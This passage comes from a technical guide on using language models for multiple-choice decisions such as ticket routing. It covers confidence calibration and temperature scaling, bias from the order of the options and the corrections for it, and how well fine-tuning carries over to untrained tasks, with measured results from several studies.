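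The better models' confidence still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4 Turbo, the right one had the higher confidence about 86% of the time. For Falcon 7B, the weakest model, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model that always assigns 0.9 to its right answers and 0.8 to its wrong ones. The model is miscalibrated, but rejecting answers with confidence below 0.85 would catch every mistake.

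### Measurements on newer models

The table shows ECE before any temperature scaling. The JevBench rows use the public questions. Zhang and colleagues scored 213 of them, and Li and Wagle scored all 231.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | JevBench | 81.4% | 0.057 | Li and Wagle |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MMBench (images) | – | 0.014 | Li and Wagle |
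| Qwen3.5-4B | MMStar (images) | 64.6% | 0.090 | Li and Wagle |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BEV Decision Mix | 67.9% | 0.070 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | BEV Decision Mix | 67.0% | 0.198 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | JevBench | 79.8% | 0.140 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | JevBench | 70.4% | 0.278 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JevBench | 54.9% | 0.395 | Zhang and colleagues |
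| Qwen3-0.6B | JevBench | 56.7% | 0.278 | Li and Wagle |
| Average of 11 models | 20 banking categories | 66.5% | 0.251 | Zhang and colleagues |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If that is true of Qwen3-8B, its average confidence on JevBench was about 98% (accuracy of 0.704 plus ECE of 0.278), although it got almost a third of the questions wrong. A developer who sent only answers with confidence below 0.9 to a person would then catch few of those mistakes.

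Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. On the BEV Decision Mix, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-32B were right about equally often, but the older and much larger Qwen3-32B had nearly three times the calibration error. Zhang and colleagues used the same readout for both, so the difference probably comes mostly from the models. Size does seem to help calibration within the Qwen3 family, at least from 1.7B to 32B on JevBench.

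Recent models aren't necessarily well calibrated either. Geuter and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 4 31B a calibration score of 58.6 out of 100 on the hard Choice questions in OpenDecisions, which corresponds to an ECE of 0.21. With the plain prompt that ends in "Answer:", the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 15 points, and the gap was 23 points for the smaller Gemma 4 12B.

The prompt can change whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For Qwen3.5-4B with the chat prompt, the best-fitting temperatures were 1.38 for Choice questions and 1.31 for yes/no questions, both above 1, which means the model was overconfident. With the plain prompt they were 0.85 and 0.66, which means it was underconfident. A developer who rewrites the prompt should therefore measure calibration again.

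### How much of the 0.057 is chance

Li and Wagle conclude from the ECE of 0.057 that Qwen3.5-4B's raw probabilities are well calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score above zero on 231 questions. If it gave 15 answers a probability of 0.53, it should get about eight right, but it could easily get six or ten. Either result would leave a gap of about 13 points between its accuracy and the probability it gave. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of canceling out.

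The binomial formula tells us how large they are on average. If each of *n* answers has a probability *p* of being right, the share of right answers has a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). The average distance from *p*, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times that:

```
average chance gap ≈ 0.8 × sqrt(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

Li and Wagle sorted the answers into 15 groups. If the groups are equal in size, each has about 15 answers. The result also depends on how the model's confidence is spread, so the table assumes a plausible spread for a perfectly calibrated model.

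| Number of groups | Confidence | Average chance gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.102 | 0.034 |
| **15** | **0.81** | | **0.056** |

The average of this spread, 0.81, matches Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy. The spread also implies an average confidence of 0.59 on wrong answers, close to the 0.60 that Li and Wagle report. If the groups instead cover equal ranges of confidence, most of the very confident answers fall into one large group, and the estimate drops to about 0.05.

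A perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of 0.05 to 0.06 in this test, and a single run could plausibly give anything from 0.03 to 0.08. The reported 0.057 is consistent with perfect calibration, but also with moderate miscalibration. If the model were five percentage points overconfident on every answer with a probability below 0.9, the expected ECE would rise only to about 0.061.

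SemIf, the letter readout of the same model, has an ECE of 0.061, and the fine-tuned reflex has 0.070. Li and Wagle present their ECE of 0.057 as better than both, but differences of 0.004 and 0.013 are too small to rank the three systems.

In some of their own experiments, Qwen3.5-4B could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning before answering, with slightly different instructions. The ECE ranged from 0.044 to 0.079 across these runs, although accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%.

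The test can still detect large errors. Chance cannot explain the 0.278 that Qwen3-0.6B scored on the same questions. For Qwen3.5-4B, the larger tests are more informative:

- On Li and Wagle's other text benchmarks, most of which have 400 to 1,200 questions, the average ECE was 0.058. Chance would account for roughly 0.03, so some of this error is probably real.
- On MMStar, which has 1,498 questions, chance would again account for about 0.03 of the 0.090.

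The larger Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 0.070 on 46,320 decisions, where chance contributes less than 0.01. The newer small Qwen models therefore seem to be off by a few percentage points on typical text decisions. They are much better calibrated than the older models, but their error is still too large for a developer to use a threshold without checking it.

### What a temperature can repair

The best-fitting temperature is the one that maximizes the average log probability of the right answers. Geuter and colleagues show how much difference using it makes for four untrained models.

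| Untrained model | Temperature for Choice questions | Capability, raw | Capability, with temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 72.9 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3.8 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4 | 59.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.4 | 78.2 | 79.0 |

Gemma 4 31B also needed a temperature of 7.2 for yes/no and Score questions. These are very large corrections. If one of two options leads by 12 logits, its raw probability is 0.999994. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 6 reduces the lead to 2 and the probability to 0.88. On the hard Choice questions, the correction cut Gemma's ECE from 0.21 to 0.08. The claim that an untrained Gemma can match Jev therefore depends on this correction.

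Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on their 20 banking categories. Correcting for option order and label preferences, which needs no labelled examples, lowered the average ECE of their eleven models only from 0.251 to 0.223. Adding a temperature lowered it to 0.088. Each model answered only 300 questions, so part of the remaining error is probably due to chance.

### What it cannot repair

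A temperature works well only when a model is overconfident, or underconfident, to a similar degree on every kind of question. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave nearly all its probability to the right answer on each of the 160 OpenDecisions questions that test negation. The temperature lowered its confidence on those questions too, and its Capability on them fell from 100 to 94.3. On 35 questions with exactly known probabilities, its Capability fell from 76.3 to 52.5.

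A higher temperature can also change the answer to a Score question, because the benchmark computes that answer as the probability-weighted average of the levels. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90 to levels 0, 1 and 2. The average is 1.88, which is closest to level 2. A temperature of 3 changes the probabilities to about 0.16, 0.26 and 0.58. Level 2 is still the most likely, but the average is now 1.42, which is closer to level 1. For Gemma 4 31B, this effect lowered the accuracy part of the score on Score questions from 64.5 to 54.1.

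A single temperature also can't remove a bias against a particular option. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even their largest model chose it too rarely, and calibration got much worse. Many routing lists include such an option, and lowering the confidence of every answer would not make the model choose it when it should.

A temperature also doesn't correct poor ranking, where wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of questions a model can answer, starting with the most confident, before more than 5% of its answers are wrong. On the 20 discussion groups, the full set of corrections lowered the ECE of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.242 to 0.096. But the share it could answer dropped from 30% to 0.3%, or one question out of 300, because a wrong answer was now among its most confident. One or two confident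 mistakes can change this measure a lot, but a threshold is supposed to prevent those mistakes.

A temperature fitted on one set of questions can make calibration worse on another. For Qwen3.6-27B, a temperature fitted on other data raised the average ECE on six public datasets from 0.065 to 0.089. Geuter and colleagues also tried their procedure on Jev, and Jev's Capability fell from 80.1 to 78.8. A developer should therefore keep the raw probabilities if they do better on the test questions.

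### How many labeled decisions it takes

A temperature is a single number, so fitting it takes little data. Zhang and colleagues used 100 to 500 labeled examples of the same question. A company that routes tickets could get these by checking a few hundred past tickets. Geuter and colleagues used 3,884 questions, but they wanted three temperatures that would work across many tasks.

If the only aim is to decide which answers to accept, even fewer labels may help. Plaut and colleagues scored models one point for a right answer, zero for declining, and minus one or two for a wrong answer. They set each model's confidence threshold using 20 labeled questions, and scores were substantially higher than when the models answered everything. A rough threshold can therefore be useful, but 20 answers are far too few to guarantee a particular accuracy.

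Fitting a temperature uses labels but leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is not fine-tuning, and the model behaves as before on every other task. Its answers to Choice and yes/no questions don't change either. The fit takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer because it only rescales scores the model has already produced.

Temperature scaling doesn't require access to the logits. Software can raise each option's probability to the power 1/T and divide each result by the sum of the results, which gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T. The method therefore works with a closed model that returns probabilities, but if the service rounds a small probability to 0.00, no temperature can make it nonzero.

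Fine-tuned models may need a temperature too. Whether fine-tuning itself improves calibration is a separate question.

### Deferring answers below 0.9

In an invented example of overconfidence, a company asks 1,000 yes/no questions about its tickets, accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.9, and sends the rest to a person. It compares two readouts that give the same answers with different probabilities. The first is calibrated, and the second is overconfident because its logits are 2.5 times as large. A temperature of 2.5 would correct it.

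| Questions | Calibrated probability | Overconfident probability | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.9999 | 294 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 184 | 16 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 225 | 75 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 120 | 80 |

With the calibrated readout, the software accepts the first 500 answers, of which 22 are wrong (4.4%). A person checks the other 500, which contain 155 of the 177 mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that a calibrated model that answers only when its probability is above 0.9 is wrong at most 10% of the time. Its error rate is usually lower, because most accepted answers have probabilities well above 0.9.

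With the overconfident readout, the software accepts 800 answers, which leaves the staff less than half as much to check, but 97 of the accepted answers (12.1%) are wrong. Their average probability is about 0.98, so the company would expect around 19 mistakes, and it gets five times as many.

Too high a temperature causes the opposite problem. If the company divided the calibrated logits by 2, the highest probability would fall from 0.98 to 0.875. None would reach 0.9, so a person would have to check all 1,000 answers.

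The company could also keep the overconfident probabilities and raise the threshold. On yes/no questions, a temperature doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so a threshold of 0.996 on the overconfident probabilities would accept the same 500 answers as 0.9 on the calibrated ones. For Gemma 4 31B, which has a yes/no temperature of 7.2, the equivalent threshold would be about 0.9999999. Software that rounds probabilities to two decimals would show 1.00 for answers both above and below that threshold.

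## Does the order of the options change the answer, and can that be corrected without training?

Listing the same options in another order often changes which one a model ranks first. A temperature cannot correct this because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had eleven untrained models sort bank customers' messages into 20 categories, then repeated the test with the list reversed. On average, 32.8% of the answers changed, a share called the *order-flip rate*. On the task with 20 discussion groups, the rate was 33.4%. Software can reduce the rate without training, even to zero, but the methods that work best run the model several times for each decision.

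Each question has one right option, so if the two orders give different answers, at least one is wrong. A flip rate of 33% therefore limits the average accuracy over the two orders to about 84%. The flip rate also varies a lot between models. On the banking messages, it was 14% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 87% for the small SmolLM2-1.7B.

### When the order matters

Reordering the options changes more answers when the list is longer. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options at random instead of reversing them. Shuffling changed 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers when there were two banking categories and 17.0% when there were 20. Answers to hard questions change even more often. On MMLU-Pro, which has at most ten options per question, shuffling changed 44.4% of the same model's answers.

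Huang and colleagues also measured the model's certainty without any effect from order, by asking about each option in its own yes/no prompt. Shuffling the full list changed more than a third of the answers when the leading option got less than 0.8 of the probability this way, but only 7% when it got at least 0.999. The ordinary readout of the full list had an average top probability between 0.93 and 0.995 in every case, so a developer who sees only that number gets little warning that the order may have decided the answer.

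In deployed software, the order of the options is often arbitrary. An agent may list its tools in the order someone registered them, or the buttons on a page in the order they appear in the layout. Adding a tool at the top of the list can then change decisions unrelated to that tool, and anyone who controls the list can influence the answer.

Decision models also change some answers when the options are reordered. Averaged over five datasets, shuffling the options changed 5.3% of Jev's answers, 13.2% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and between 12% and 31% of those from five open models that their makers had fine-tuned for decisions. For two models not fine-tuned for decisions, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, the figures were 14.4% and 22.8%.

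### Preferences for letters and for positions

A model may have a *label prior*, which is a preference for certain labels, such as the letter A, whatever options they mark. It may also have a *position bias*, which is a preference for certain places in the list, such as the top line, whatever letter is there. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separated the two on models that are now long out of date. One test left the options in place and reversed only the letters, so that the list ran from D to A. Another reversed the lines and kept each letter attached to its option.

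On MMLU, reversing the letters changed 19% of the answers of Google's Gemini Pro, and reversing the lines changed 32%. For the three strongest models in the study, reversing the lines had the larger effect in 17 of 18 comparisons. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern, though some had extreme preferences. On one science test, the smallest Llama 2 model answered A to 57% of the questions, although A was correct for 23%, and it never answered D.

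In an ordinary lettered prompt, A is always on the top line, so the preferences for letters and for positions combine into one preference for each line. Zhang and colleagues propose two corrections that act on this combined preference, so a developer doesn't need to know how much of it comes from the letters.

### Dividing out the label prior

One correction estimates the preference and divides it out. The software keeps the average probability *q* that the model has given each line over many past inputs. It needs no right answers for this. For a new input, it divides each line's probability *p* by that average, raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

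```
corrected_j = p_j / q_j^α     (then rescale so that the results add up to one)
```

Suppose the averages for three lines are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a new ticket gets 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. With α = 1, the division gives 0.90, 1.33 and 0.75, which rescale to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Line 2 now ranks first, because 0.40 is above its average while 0.45 is below line 1's. A smaller α removes only part of the preference. Zhang and colleagues use 0.75, which they chose using labeled questions.

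The method assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the lines. If billing is always on line 1 and 80% of tickets are about billing, the high average for line 1 is mostly correct, and dividing by it lowers the probability of the right answer.

This probably explains why the correction lowered accuracy on BEV Decision Mix, the set of 46,320 decisions. Adding it to the rotation method described below reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0% and Qwen3-32B's from 67.6% to 65.6%. For the 9B model, most of the drop came from yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.6%. The answers to those questions are unbalanced, so always giving the most common answer to each question would be right 73.6% of the time.

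Zhang and colleagues also tried estimating the preference from neutral inputs, such as an empty text, so that real tickets could not distort the estimate. At the same strength, this lowered the 9B model's overall accuracy further, to 62.1%, but raised its accuracy on choices among several options by almost two points. On the two tasks with 20 options, the original correction added 1.5 and 0.7 points. The correction is therefore worth using only if a test on labeled decisions shows that it helps.

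### Averaging over rotations

The other correction needs no estimate of the preference. A *rotation* moves the top option to the bottom of the list and every other option up one line, while the letters stay where they are. A list of K options has K rotations, and over all of them each option appears once on each line. The software runs the model on every rotation, takes the logarithm of each option's probability, and averages:

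```
z_i  = (1/K) × sum over all rotations t of log q_t(i)
P(i) = exp(z_i) / sum over all options m of exp(z_m)
```

Here q_t(i) is the probability of option *i* in rotation *t*. The reason for averaging logarithms becomes clear if the bias simply adds to the logits. Suppose an option's logit is c_i, its support from the text, plus b_j, a bonus for the line *j* on which it stands. The softmax divides by a total Z_t, which differs from one rotation to the next, so

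```
log q_t(i) = c_i + b_j − log Z_t
z_i        = c_i + (average of all b) − (average of all log Z)
```

Each option appears on each line once, so all options receive the same bonuses. The last two terms are therefore equal for all options and cancel in the softmax, which leaves exactly the softmax of the support from the text.

Averaging the probabilities themselves lacks this property, because the software divides each rotation's numbers by a different total, Z_t, before adding them. In this invented example, the text supports billing with 0.50, technical with 0.45 and account with 0.05. The model's bias multiplies the weight of the option on line 1 by 16 and the weight of the option on line 2 by 4.

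| Order of the list | Billing | Technical | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| technical, billing, account | 0.216 | 0.778 | 0.005 |
| billing, account, technical | 0.925 | 0.052 | 0.023 |
| account, technical, billing | 0.161 | 0.581 | 0.258 |
| **Average of probabilities** | 0.434 | 0.470 | 0.096 |
| **Average of logarithms, rescaled** | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |

In two of the three orders, the biased model would send the ticket to the technical team. Averaging the probabilities leads to the same mistake, while averaging their logarithms recovers the original numbers.

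### What the rotations achieve

Real models are only roughly additive. If they were exactly so, reversing the list would change nothing after the averaging. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, rotations alone, without the label prior, had these average effects on the eleven models:

| | Banking, 20 options | Discussion groups, 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Order-flip rate, one order | 0.328 | 0.334 |
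| Order-flip rate, all rotations | 0.138 | 0.183 |
| Accuracy, one order | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| Accuracy, all rotations | 73.7% | 66.8% |

All eleven models improved on both tasks and both measures, but SmolLM2-1.7B accounts for much of the average gain in accuracy. Its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 66.7% on the banking messages and from 25.7% to 61.0% on the discussion groups. Without it, the average gain falls from 7.2 to 5.4 points on the banking messages and from 5.9 to 3.0 points on the discussion groups.

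Rotating the options protects against an unlucky order but doesn't give the model any new ability, so the gain also depends on how bad the original order was. Zhang and colleagues scored every rotation separately for two models on two tasks. The average over all rotations was 3.5 to 9.3 points more accurate than the worst single order, but slightly less accurate than the best one.

Rotating the options helps much less on short lists. On the public JevBench questions that Zhang and colleagues scored, which have 3.6 options on average, rotation raised accuracy by 0.6 points across eight models, with a margin of −0.4 to +1.8. On a yes/no task, the two rotations cover every possible order, so flips fell from 18% to zero, but accuracy didn't reliably improve.

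### Paying for fewer rotations

A list of 18 options needs 18 runs of the model instead of one. The runs share the text before the list, so the software can reuse part of the computation, but they still take a lot of time for a method whose appeal is speed.

Many decisions are clear after a few rotations. Zhang and colleagues therefore read the rotations in an order that moves each option far from its previous place, and keep a running average of each option's log probability. They stop when the gap between the top two averages reaches a threshold. A threshold of 6 means the leading option is about 400 times as probable as the runner-up. They use a gap between log probabilities because a gap between probabilities can't exceed 1 and is close to 1 for almost every confident answer.

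Setting the threshold takes no labels, because the aim is only to match the answer that all the rotations would give. The software runs every rotation on several hundred past inputs and checks how often stopping early at each candidate threshold would have changed the answer. It then picks the lowest threshold for which, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of answers would change.

On an 18-option routing question, this rule used 7.3 rotations per decision and raised the speed from 16.7 to 37.2 decisions a second. On new inputs it disagreed with the full average 1.3% of the time, slightly above the 1% target. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the threshold and checked it on the same inputs, which makes the disagreement rate look lower than it will be on new ones. When they used separate inputs for the check, the rule used 10.6 rotations per decision on the same question. It met the target for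 Qwen2.5-7B on both tasks tested and missed it for Qwen3-8B on both.

### Why flips remain after a full rotation

Rotating a list changes which option comes first but keeps the same options next to each other, as if they stood in a circle. Three options can form two different circles, and K options can form (K − 1)!, which is about 10¹⁷ for 20 options. Averaging over rotations covers only the circle that the caller's list belongs to, and shuffling a list of 20 options almost always produces a different one.

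Even the order of the unlikely options affects the answer. In questions with 20 options, Huang and colleagues kept the model's three leading candidates on the same lines, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17, to which the yes/no prompts had given almost no probability. This changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, about as many as shuffling only the three candidates (14.0%). A fixed bonus for each line cannot produce this effect, so a correction that assumes such a bonus cannot remove it.

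Sorting the options alphabetically before building the prompt removes the flips and takes very little computation. The model then receives the same prompt however the caller lists the options, so the answer cannot depend on the caller's order. Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting before rotating, though they did not measure it. Sorting alone doesn't reduce the bias, however. If the model favors the top line, it will now favor "account" over "billing" on every ticket, so an answer can be wrong every time even when the flip rate is zero.

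### Shortlisting before comparing

Huang and colleagues combine a fixed order with a shorter list, in a method they call *Runoff*:

1. The software asks about each option in its own yes/no prompt and turns the answers into a probability for each option.
2. It keeps the leading options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, and never fewer than three.
3. It lists only these, ranked by that probability, and averages the logarithms over all rotations of the short list.

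None of these steps uses the caller's order, so the answer cannot depend on it. The rejected options also can't affect the final comparison, because they are no longer in the prompt. With 20 options and a shortlist of four, the model reads 20 single options and four lists of four, or 36 entries in total. With a full rotation, it reads 20 lists of 20, or 400 entries.

Runoff is therefore faster than full rotation on long lists and slightly slower on short ones. With Qwen3-8B, Runoff took 77 milliseconds per banking decision and full rotation took 308, but on JevBench Runoff took 77 and full rotation 67. Averaged over five datasets, shuffling the options changed 22.8% of the model's answers with a single prompt, 11.6% with full rotation and none with Runoff. Accuracy was 63.5% with a single prompt, 66.8% with full rotation and 65.8% with Runoff.

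The missing point of accuracy is lost mainly because the shortlist sometimes leaves out the right option. With Qwen3-8B, this happened on about 10% of questions, and the comparison could not get those right. The loss is largest on exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 12B got 60.1% right with full rotation and 57.0% with Runoff, which was no better than with a single prompt.

Rotating the shortlist still improves accuracy. When Huang and colleagues listed the shortlist only once, always in ranked order, the answers were just as independent of the caller's order, but accuracy fell from 69.0% to 67.3%, averaged over two models and five datasets. This is probably because the model's preference for certain positions in the list then always helped the same candidate.

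Runoff also works with models available only through a company's interface. It reduced Jev's flips from 5.3% to 0.9%, while full rotation reduced them to 2.2%. Some flips remain because Jev's answers vary slightly between identical requests, which no arrangement of the options can fix.

### Reordering again and again

*IJev* (Zhang, 2026), which comes from outside the Nokia team, keeps all the options and uses far more computation. It also starts by ranking the options with separate yes/no prompts. It then averages the probabilities over all rotations of that ranking, divides out a label prior, and sorts the options by the result to get the order for the next round. After 20 rounds, it averages the probabilities from every round. Each round usually uses a different circular order, so the final answer depends less on any one of them.

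These results are all for Qwen3-8B on 20 banking categories. Huang and colleagues used 300 questions, Zhang used 799, and the tests ran on different hardware, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Flips | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 questions | One prompt | 73.0% | 17.0% | – |
| 300 questions | All rotations | 78.0% | 10.3% | 0.31 |
| 300 questions | Runoff | 76.7% | 0% | 0.08 |
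| 799 questions | One prompt | 75.8% | 18.4% | 0.03 |
| 799 questions | All rotations, with label prior | 81.2% | 7.6% | 0.59 |
| 799 questions | IJev, 20 rounds | 81.7% | 0% | 12.0 |

The zero for IJev follows from how the method works, and Zhang did not confirm it by repeating the 20 rounds on shuffled lists. The half-point gain in accuracy over a single set of rotations could easily be chance. The evidence for better calibration is stronger. Expected calibration error was lower than with one set of rotations for all five models on all five benchmarks, and for Qwen3-8B on the banking questions it fell from 0.175 to 0.135.

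Twelve seconds is a very long time to spend on that, even though five to ten rounds bring most of the benefit. In the Nokia tests, applying a temperature brought the same model's error to 0.095 on a similar banking task, so IJev mainly suits developers who have no labels and don't need speed. Anyone who only wants to eliminate flips can stop IJev after one round, which takes 0.8 seconds and gets 80.4% right.

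A guarantee of order-invariance covers only the order of the options. IJev estimates its label prior from the other inputs in the same batch, so a ticket's answer can still change with the other tickets in its batch. None of these methods protects against other causes of error, such as a misleading option name that overrides its definition.

### Shuffling the options during training

Fine-tuning can correct for option order without adding computation when the model runs. Shuffling the options in the training examples, as the Jeff recipe does, should weaken any preference for one line or label.

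Li and Wagle trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on text, then repeated the MMBench image test, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the options. The original model chose the same option every time on 87.6% of the questions, and three fine-tuned versions did so on 90.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to between 84.1% and 85.3%. The original model had already answered nearly all the newly correct questions correctly in some orders, so the gain came mostly from answering more consistently.

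The improvement was modest, and the answer to about one question in ten still depended on the order of the options. Li and Wagle did not train a version without shuffling, so other parts of the training may have contributed to the improvement.

Training can even create a new preference. In Qwen's tokenizer, the labels 1 and 10 begin with the same token, the digit 1. On 658 MMLU-Pro questions with ten numbered options, the original model chose option 1 on 123 questions and option 10 on 45. After full fine-tuning with Li and Wagle's default settings, it chose option 1 on 147 and option 10 on 24, and it got 15 fewer of the 658 questions right.

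Training for decisions doesn't remove the problem in other fine-tuned models either. Torchcast 12B, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B, had an average flip rate of 15.6% in the tests by Huang and colleagues, compared with 14.4% for the original Gemma. Shuffling the options changed 11.7% of Torchcast's answers on the banking test, even though its training data included messages from the same collection.

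Extra passes also help trained models, though they often improve calibration more than accuracy. Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, averaged the answers of small open decision models over shuffled lists of options. Sixteen passes raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, while two passes cut the calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03. On MMLU, the decision model kev-0.8B reached 46.0% accuracy with 32 passes, but the 4B model in the same family scored 72.4% with one. A developer who can run dozens of passes would do better to run a larger model once or twice.

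## Does fine-tuning carry over to decisions it was not trained on?

Fine-tuning carries over well to new data for the kind of task the model was trained on, but much less reliably to other kinds of task. A model trained on requests to voice assistants and online shops also sorts a bank's messages more accurately, but the same training can make it worse at yes/no questions. Small models gain far more from fine-tuning than large ones do on datasets their trainers did not build.

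Most developers will use a fine-tuned model for decisions it was not trained on. Anyone who downloads a decision model will give it questions that its makers never saw. Even a company that trains a model on its own tickets will later add new teams, rules and products.

### Five training mixtures

Li and Wagle tested how the choice of training data affects decisions the model was not trained on. They trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-0.6B on five mixtures of public datasets, with no labels from a teacher model. In these runs they updated all the weights and added a penalty (a KL anchor) for changing the model's other behavior.

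| Mixture | Questions | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 95,461 | Half intent questions, half common-sense questions |
| Reasoning 9k | 9,000 | 3,000 intent questions, 6,000 from six reasoning datasets |
| Reasoning 21k | 21,000 | 3,000 intent questions, 18,000 from the same six datasets |
| Reasoning 30k | 30,000 | The 21,000 above, plus 9,000 from three more datasets |
| Reasoning and long texts | 12,000 | The 9,000 above, plus 3,000 about long documents |

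An *intent* question asks what a user wants, such as canceling an order, and offers 27 to 151 possible answers. The reasoning datasets cover short arguments, everyday physics, and whether a statement follows from given rules.

None of the mixtures includes Banking77 or JevBench. Li and Wagle also removed every training question that shared 13 words in a row with a test question. Some category names in the intent data also occur in Banking77, but none of the customers' messages do.

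The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B. JevBench has 74 public yes/no questions, and the right answer to 35 of them is "yes". It also has 37 public questions longer than 1,500 tokens.

| Training mixture | Steps | Banking77 | JevBench | JevBench ECE | "Yes" answers (of 74) | Long questions right (of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69.0% | 81.4% | 0.057 | 36 | 21 |
| Intent, short run | 100 | 74.6% | 77.5% | 0.092 | 55 | 22 |
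| Intent | 2,984 | 76.7% | 74.9% | 0.134 | 49 | 17 |
| Reasoning 9k | 282 | 75.9% | 81.4% | 0.067 | 44 | 23 |
| Reasoning 21k | 657 | 74.8% | 78.8% | 0.094 | 43 | 19 |
| Reasoning 30k | 938 | 74.0% | 77.1% | 0.094 | 43 | 17 |
| Reasoning and long texts | 375 | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.070 | 45 | 22 |

Accuracy on Banking77 rose in every run, by 4.9 to 7.7 points. These gains are larger than the margin of error, which is under two points on the benchmark's 3,080 questions. The short run achieved most of the gain with only 3,000 questions from the intent mixture, about half of them intent questions. But even the best run closed less than half of the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol's 86.0%.

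On JevBench, no fine-tuned model beat the original. The model trained on the 9,000-question reasoning mixture tied with it at 188 right answers, gaining 14 questions that the original had missed and losing 14 that the original had got right. The full intent run gained 8 questions and lost 23, a difference that chance would produce about once in a hundred tries. The other declines are small enough that chance could explain them.

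A LoRA version trained on the 12,000-question mixture reached 84.0%, but its six additional correct answers over the untrained model could also be due to chance.

### How narrow training does harm

The full intent run made the model more likely to answer "yes". The probability of "yes" rose on 58 of the 74 yes/no questions, and the number of "yes" answers rose from 36 to 49. The model made 11 new mistakes on these questions, and the right answer was "no" for 10 of them.

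The intent mixture contains no yes/no questions, so the model did not learn the bias by copying a pattern of answers. Li and Wagle point out that a model can solve most intent questions by matching keywords. This may explain the bias, because a "yes" option usually describes the thing to look for and so tends to share words with the state. They also found that misleading keywords led the trained model to wrong answers more often on hard questions.

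Fine-tuning also lowered the average probability of options such as "none of these" from 0.056 to 0.010. Such an option was right in only 250 of the 95,461 training questions. A company could easily make the same mistake if all its training tickets belong to billing, technical, account or sales. The trained router may then send a job application to one of those teams even when "none of these" is on the list.

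The model also became more confident in its mistakes. The average probability it gave to its wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73, and ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.134. Chance cannot explain an ECE of 0.134 on 231 questions, but it could explain the ECEs of the two best mixtures, 0.067 and 0.070.

A developer who tested only on new examples of the training tasks would have missed all this. On held-out questions from Bitext, one of the three intent datasets, the loss fell from 0.65 to 0.001 during the run in which JevBench accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Geuter and colleagues met a similar problem when they compared rankings of ten decision models to find a test that would predict official JevBench scores. The ranking on held-out questions from their own training pool had a correlation of only 0.45 with the official ranking, compared with 0.98 for the ranking on OpenDecisions.

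Similar wording does not reliably predict whether fine-tuning will carry over either. The intent mixture shares more vocabulary with JevBench than the 9,000-question reasoning mixture does, but led to worse results because it lacked the right kinds of question. Questions with two options make up 32% of JevBench, 22% of the reasoning mixture and none of the intent mixture. The reasoning mixture also includes questions whose right answer is "unknown" or "none of the above". With the reasoning mixture, "yes" answers fell to 44 and accuracy returned to its original level.

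That recovery may be smaller on other data, because Li and Wagle designed the later mixtures after studying the model's mistakes on the public JevBench questions. They therefore treat these results as exploratory.

### Long documents or fewer steps?

Adding more reasoning questions made the 4B model worse. After the 30,000-question run, it got ten JevBench questions wrong that it had got right after the 9,000-question run, and it got no new ones right. Six of the ten were long, although long questions make up only 16% of the benchmark. No text in the intent or reasoning mixtures is longer than about 570 words, and Li and Wagle suspected that training on short texts had made the model worse at reading long ones.

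They therefore added 3,000 questions about contracts, articles and sets of 20 paragraphs, with median lengths of 2,100 to 6,800 tokens. The resulting model got 22 of the 37 long questions right, compared with 17 after the 30,000-question run. They conclude that training texts should be as long as the texts the model will see later.

The number of training steps explains the same results at least as well. The three runs with fewer than 400 steps got 22 or 23 long questions right, and two of them included no long documents. The three runs with more than 600 steps got between 17 and 19 right. Separating the two explanations would require training on long documents for 900 steps or more.

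The evidence for including long documents in training is somewhat better for the 0.6B model. The mixture with long documents raised its number of right answers on long questions from 7 to 14 without losing any of the original 7, and the other mixtures reached 9 to 13. Including some long texts is a sensible precaution for a developer whose software will judge long documents, but stopping training early may matter as much.

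### What the small model gained

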